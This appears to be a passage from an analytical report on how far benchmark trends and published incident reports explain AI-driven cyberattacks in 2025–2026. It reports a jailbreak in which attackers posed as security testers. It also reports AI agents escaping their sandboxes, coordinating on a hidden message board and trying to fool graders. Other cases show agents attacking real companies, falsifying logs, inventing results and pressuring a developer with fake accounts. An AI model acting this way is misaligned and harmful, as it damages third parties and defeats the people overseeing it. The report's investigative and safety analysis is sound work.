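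The low-elicitation forecast could have helped to separate these explanations. If later models had beaten it in the same simple scaffold with the same limits, better elicitation by the evaluators could not have been the reason. The closest available figure is Sonnet 4.5's 55% on the public leaderboard in September 2025, which reached the level of the low-elicitation forecast four months early. But the leaderboard used a different agent and may mix results from several, so this only weakly suggests that the models themselves improved faster than forecast.

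### Surprise and cause

An analyst can use a trend to judge how surprising a result is, but not to identify which component caused it. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model, sometimes the developer's own agent, and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. Each point on METR's chart represents a model together with a scaffold, so the trend already includes past scaffold improvements.

Suppose horizons have been doubling 2.5 times a year, with better models contributing 1.5 doublings and better scaffolds one. If the models stopped improving and scaffolds began to contribute all 2.5, new results would still be on trend. AISI's trend is a better, though imperfect, guide to the models themselves because AISI uses a simple scaffold and a fixed token limit.

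Comparing a real attack with a trend is harder still, because attackers don't work under test conditions. They may use far more than 2.5 million tokens and try many targets. Under the curve given earlier, with *b* = 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete an eight-hour task one time in nine. In 20 independent attempts, it would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. So one impressive break-in during a large campaign could come from a model with an unremarkable horizon.

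Real work can also be much harder than a benchmark suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison covers research work, not hacking, and the benchmark horizons are extrapolations. But if the gap is anywhere near as large for hacking, the benchmark trend gives little reason to expect an agent to carry out an attack as long as its benchmark horizon against a defended company on the first try.

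## What published incident reports let an analyst conclude

In a test, the evaluator chooses the model, scaffold and budget, and can repeat the task. After a real break-in, an analyst has only what the companies and agencies involved have published. These organizations mostly explain how the attack happened and what they have fixed, and rarely consider whether an older model could have done the same. Even so, the disclosures made between November 2025 and October 2026 contain enough detail to rule out some explanations.

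### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes an operation by the Chinese state-sponsored group GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

Anthropic's best-known figure, that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, measures AI's share of the labour. Anthropic inferred it largely from the pace and volume of requests. It first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. Claude scanned networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets, built the software around Claude and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack,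 such as to approve the use of stolen passwords or decide which data to take.

The share of the work done by an AI is a poor measure of the AI's skill. If people make five decisions and an AI runs 5,000 commands, the AI has done 99.9% of the work by count, but one bad decision by the people could make all 5,000 commands useless.

Other details are evidence against unusual technical ability. The attackers relied mostly on free, widely used security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote little malware of their own. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also mean that some of the 80–90% of the work done by Claude was wasted.

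The group's main technical contribution was the scaffold, which connected Claude Code to the tools and divided each attack among several Claude agents. The product's normal safeguards were on, and the group got Claude to cooperate by passing the work off as legitimate security testing.

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 names the product but not the model version, so nobody outside the company can compare the model with an older one. It credits three recent developments: more intelligent models, agents that can work on their own for longer, and access to tools. Only the first is purely about the model. An older model might have managed something similar with the same scaffold, since Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the Incalmo toolkit could take all 48 databases from a simulated network. But that network, presumably unlike some of GTG-1002's targets, had no defenders.

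Anthropic also described the campaign as an escalation from one it had reported in August 2025. In that earlier campaign, a criminal used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations but directed the work much more closely. The later campaign may have involved less human direction because the models had improved, or because a state-sponsored group had built a better scaffold than a lone criminal could.

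Several security researchers doubted the account itself, Dan Goodin reported in Ars Technica. Dan Tentler found it hard to believe that the attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else could, and Kevin Beaumont saw nothing new in the attackers' methods. Others complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders check whether the same group has attacked them.

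Those indicators would have helped outsiders confirm the break-ins, but they would have done less to confirm the 80–90% figure for automation, because a trace on a victim's network rarely shows whether a person or a model issued the command. Only Anthropic's own logs can establish that figure. The objection about methods is fair, but it applies to claims of new hacking skill, and Anthropic's main claim was about automation. Better elicitation by a capable human organisation fits the public evidence at least as well as a stronger model does.

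### The attack on Hugging Face

Much more is public about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has published a technical report. Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, also investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

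OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on tasks from ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but flaws in software the agents shared let them reach the internet and one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

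No person directed the attack, but people had a chance to prevent it. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to an earlier ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

**Safeguards.** OpenAI had left its production safeguards off to measure the models' maximum capability. The agents ran without the hacking classifiers, the instructions that tell OpenAI's products to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary tests, running the model in a production scaffold with its usual instructions could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI identifies the scaffold as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another. This scaffold changed the model's tendency to attack, presumably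 without reducing its skill, unlike scaffolds such as Naptime and Incalmo, which changed what models could do.

The benchmark itself made agents more likely to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents given impossible tasks searched widely for another way to pass.

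The two investigations differ on why the agents then turned to Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could fool it. The attack was unnecessary in any case. Within hours the agents had found a general way to produce the right answers. They believed the grader would also check how they had got them, but OpenAI was not running that check.

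Many agents ran for several days, and some had reasoning budgets far larger than OpenAI's products offer. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI withheld some figures as intellectual property, including the budgets that agents mentioned in their messages. Without these figures, an outsider can't work out how well an older model would have done with the same resources.

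OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that it describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and cooperation between agents, among other things. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the internal model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Wijk and colleagues.

Those shares depend on how many agents OpenAI started with each model, so they don't by themselves show that the internal model was far more capable. Wijk and colleagues report a total of tens of thousands of agents but don't break it down by model. If 95% of all the agents ran the internal model, agents running either model were equally likely to take part.

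An analyst can roughly compare the two models using runs in which the agent found the message board. Wijk and colleagues received records of 1,074 such runs by the internal model and 122 by GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, about 29% of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 62% of the internal model's. But the gap could come from willingness or timing as easily as from skill. The 5% is also ambiguous, because Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, gives it as GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity, not of the agents.

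Describing a model as "comparable in scale" doesn't settle the question either, because a model can improve a great deal without getting larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, did far better on a hacking test than its predecessor, which used the same base model.

GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack is more informative. After other agents shared a working exploit, one of its agents reproduced it and ran code on another Hugging Face server, but failed to get further. So a model already on sale to the public could carry out this step once somebody had worked out the method. The incident doesn't show whether the model could have found the method itself, just as recognising the flaws Mythos Preview found, once someone had pointed to the right code, didn't show whether older models could have found them.

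OpenAI's review of its training records suggests that the internal model differed in propensity, which can change without the model becoming better at hacking. During one of the training runs that produced it, the model probed beyond its intended limits increasingly often, and serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded results the model obtained in these ways.

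**Cooperation.** Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. Their clearest examples come from the agents' research into the grader, where some agents did what a lone agent can't and risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, so that the others could learn from the result.

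The case is weaker for the break-in itself. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, and early the next morning it found the first way to extract data from the company's servers. A second agent ran its own code on them that afternoon. Hundreds of others joined that day, and by OpenAI's account they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

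Sharing must have sped this up. But more agents also meant more chances at each step, as in the experiments with teams of hacking agents. If each of 500 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a way in, at least one would succeed 99% of the time without cooperation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, without further experiments, they can't tell how hard the milestones were or how much the coordination helped or distracted the agents.

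The decisive test would be to run the internal model, GPT-5.6 Sol and an older model in the same replica with the same total budget, each with and without the message board. METR and Redwood could not do this because they had no access to the internal model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a test of Claude models in a simplified replica of the Hugging Face attack. The exploits were deliberately easy, so that the test measured willingness rather than skill. None of eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in a way that encouraged *reward hacking* (earning a task's reward by a route its designers did not intend) attacked in 38% of runs, while ordinary Opus 4.8 never did. Training that changed the model's habits was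 therefore enough to produce the attack when the technical steps were easy.

The published evidence about the Hugging Face incident is strongest on the agents' propensity, their effort and their unplanned access to one another. The agents also showed skill by finding and exploiting zero-days. It is unknown how much of that skill was new with the internal model.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the six runs, of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, while collecting records for METR.

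All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but someone had left access open by mistake. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. In each run, a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours, without the safeguards of Anthropic's products but with the model's usual safety training.

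| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable, then broke into an outside organisation's machine |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had almost the same name, and took user data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a password leaked by one of them |
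| Internal research model | Lost contact with its target and attacked an unrelated company before recognising that it was real |

Access best explains how these break-ins were possible. In the first three disclosed incidents, Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. In the fourth, it found a password in a file. An analyst would expect this if a change in access, rather than a stronger model, had enabled the break-ins. The dates also fit, because the early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system months before Anthropic tested Mythos 5. By contrast, OpenAI's agents needed a zero-day just to reach the internet.

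The Mythos 5 incident is the hardest to attribute to access alone. The technique was well known, but the model took almost 1,900 actions and worked through a series of obstacles to publish its package. An older model might have given up, but nobody has published a test of this.

An error in Anthropic's scaffold contributed to the January incident by preventing the early version of Opus 4.6 from stopping. The model first tried to stop when it detected that it had made its task impossible, and it tried seven more times during the run. If the scaffold had let it stop, it might not have attacked anyone.

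### What Anthropic's replays tested

Open access made it possible for Claude to attack real systems, but it doesn't explain why Claude did so. To study why, Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents. It cut off the record of a run at a chosen point, changed something the model had seen, and let the model continue from there. The model's skill is the same in every version of a replay, so a difference in its actions shows how it tends to respond to the changed information.

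| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Said so far more often (88%, up from about 11%), but went ahead about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the system was real | Stopped trying to publish the package by its original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | Still acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% |
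| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was forbidden | Acted against it in 23%, mostly by only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A direct instruction that access was forbidden | Never acted against it |

Permission evidently affected Opus 4.7's behavior more than whether its target was real. It had treated anything it could reach from the exercise as something it was allowed to attack. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% when it had taken three turns since reading it.

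Anthropic changed its account of the incidents because of these results. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

One test undermined the first account. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly treated it as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes the model's behaviour as a combination of recklessness and *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It also examined the models' internal activity for signs of hidden doubt,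 but considers the results inconclusive.

The replays weakened a second claim from July. The internal research model had stopped after it recognised a real company, and Anthropic had taken this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models behave better. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been luck.

Anthropic first explained the incidents by access, then by access and propensity. Neither explanation requires the models to have gained new hacking skill, so the change doesn't affect the evidence about ability.

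### How newer models behaved

Anthropic also tested whether its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, would have done the same. It first had them take over at key moments in the old records. They usually backed off more often than the original models, but in the internal research model's run, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. This kind of test is somewhat unfair to a new model, because the model inherits a long series of bad decisions it might never have made.

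Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that start from the beginning. One was a faulty capture-the-flag task that models could solve only by going out of bounds. Another gave models ordinary computing jobs that they couldn't finish without breaking out of the test environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Runs with an attempt to break out |
|---|---|---|
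| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An incident is a poor guide to which model is the strongest, because harmful behaviour did not simply grow with ability. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic calls the most capable of these models, never tried to break out and did severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst in both exercises, but by Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to break out more often.

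The contrast between models is more reliable than the percentages. Another AI ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. The newer models caused severe harm only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were fake.

Training probably explains part of the improvement. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without some exercises meant to teach a model to respect limits and accept failure. It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Because both models share a starting point, this comparison isolates the effect of training much better than a comparison between different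 generations of models. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI had its own incident within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes agents that took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a hacking test. The test conditions were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

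The test ran from July 25 to 28 and consisted of 122 attempts at two challenges. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 unauthorised actions, none of which succeeded as an attack. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that these occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In one case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

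Because the attempts failed, they are evidence of propensity, not of new ability. They are unusually good evidence because the number of comparable runs is known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, when AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. The behaviour looks far rarer in Anthropic's runs, at six in 141,006, but both figures can be right if few of those runs gave Claude a similar reason to look beyond the exercise.

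AISI had not expected behaviour this severe, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because those models were more aware of being tested. If test awareness is the reason, the lower rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in simulations may not carry over to a real network.

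### What the investigators could not test

Of these incidents, only AISI's has a usable count of comparable attempts. Reports on GTG-1002 give the number of targets but not the number of attempts. Those on Hugging Face give the total number of agents but not how many used each model. Anthropic gives the number of runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, but not how many of those runs gave it a similar reason to look for the flag there.

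The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they come from organisations that searched for them. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Few other developers have published a search on that scale, so an apparent cluster of incidents in the summer of 2026 may partly reflect when companies began searching.

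Investigators who have the logs can't always read them all themselves. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attacking agents were. The records were also missing just under a tenth of the relevant activity, and about 7% contained entries the attacking agents had falsified, apparently only as small tests.

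The companies also control what investigators may publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' account, and removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. That context would help show whether the model had gained skill or only different habits. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

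Anthropic designed and ran the replays of its own incidents, and used its own models to grade most of the results. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to its staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. METR's October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate and much more limited. It

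 was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report for August and can't serve as a check on the incident replays. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but made no redactions.

Access to the model matters more than access to the logs. An investigator with the logs can reconstruct what an agent did, but only someone who can run the model again can find out how often it would succeed, or whether it would have succeeded alone. OpenAI had locked away the weights of the models behind the Hugging Face attack by July 23 and stopped running the main one on July 25, before reaching its agreement with METR and Redwood on July 29. This was a sensible precaution, but it left the investigators with a record of one attack and no way to repeat any part of it with the model that led it.
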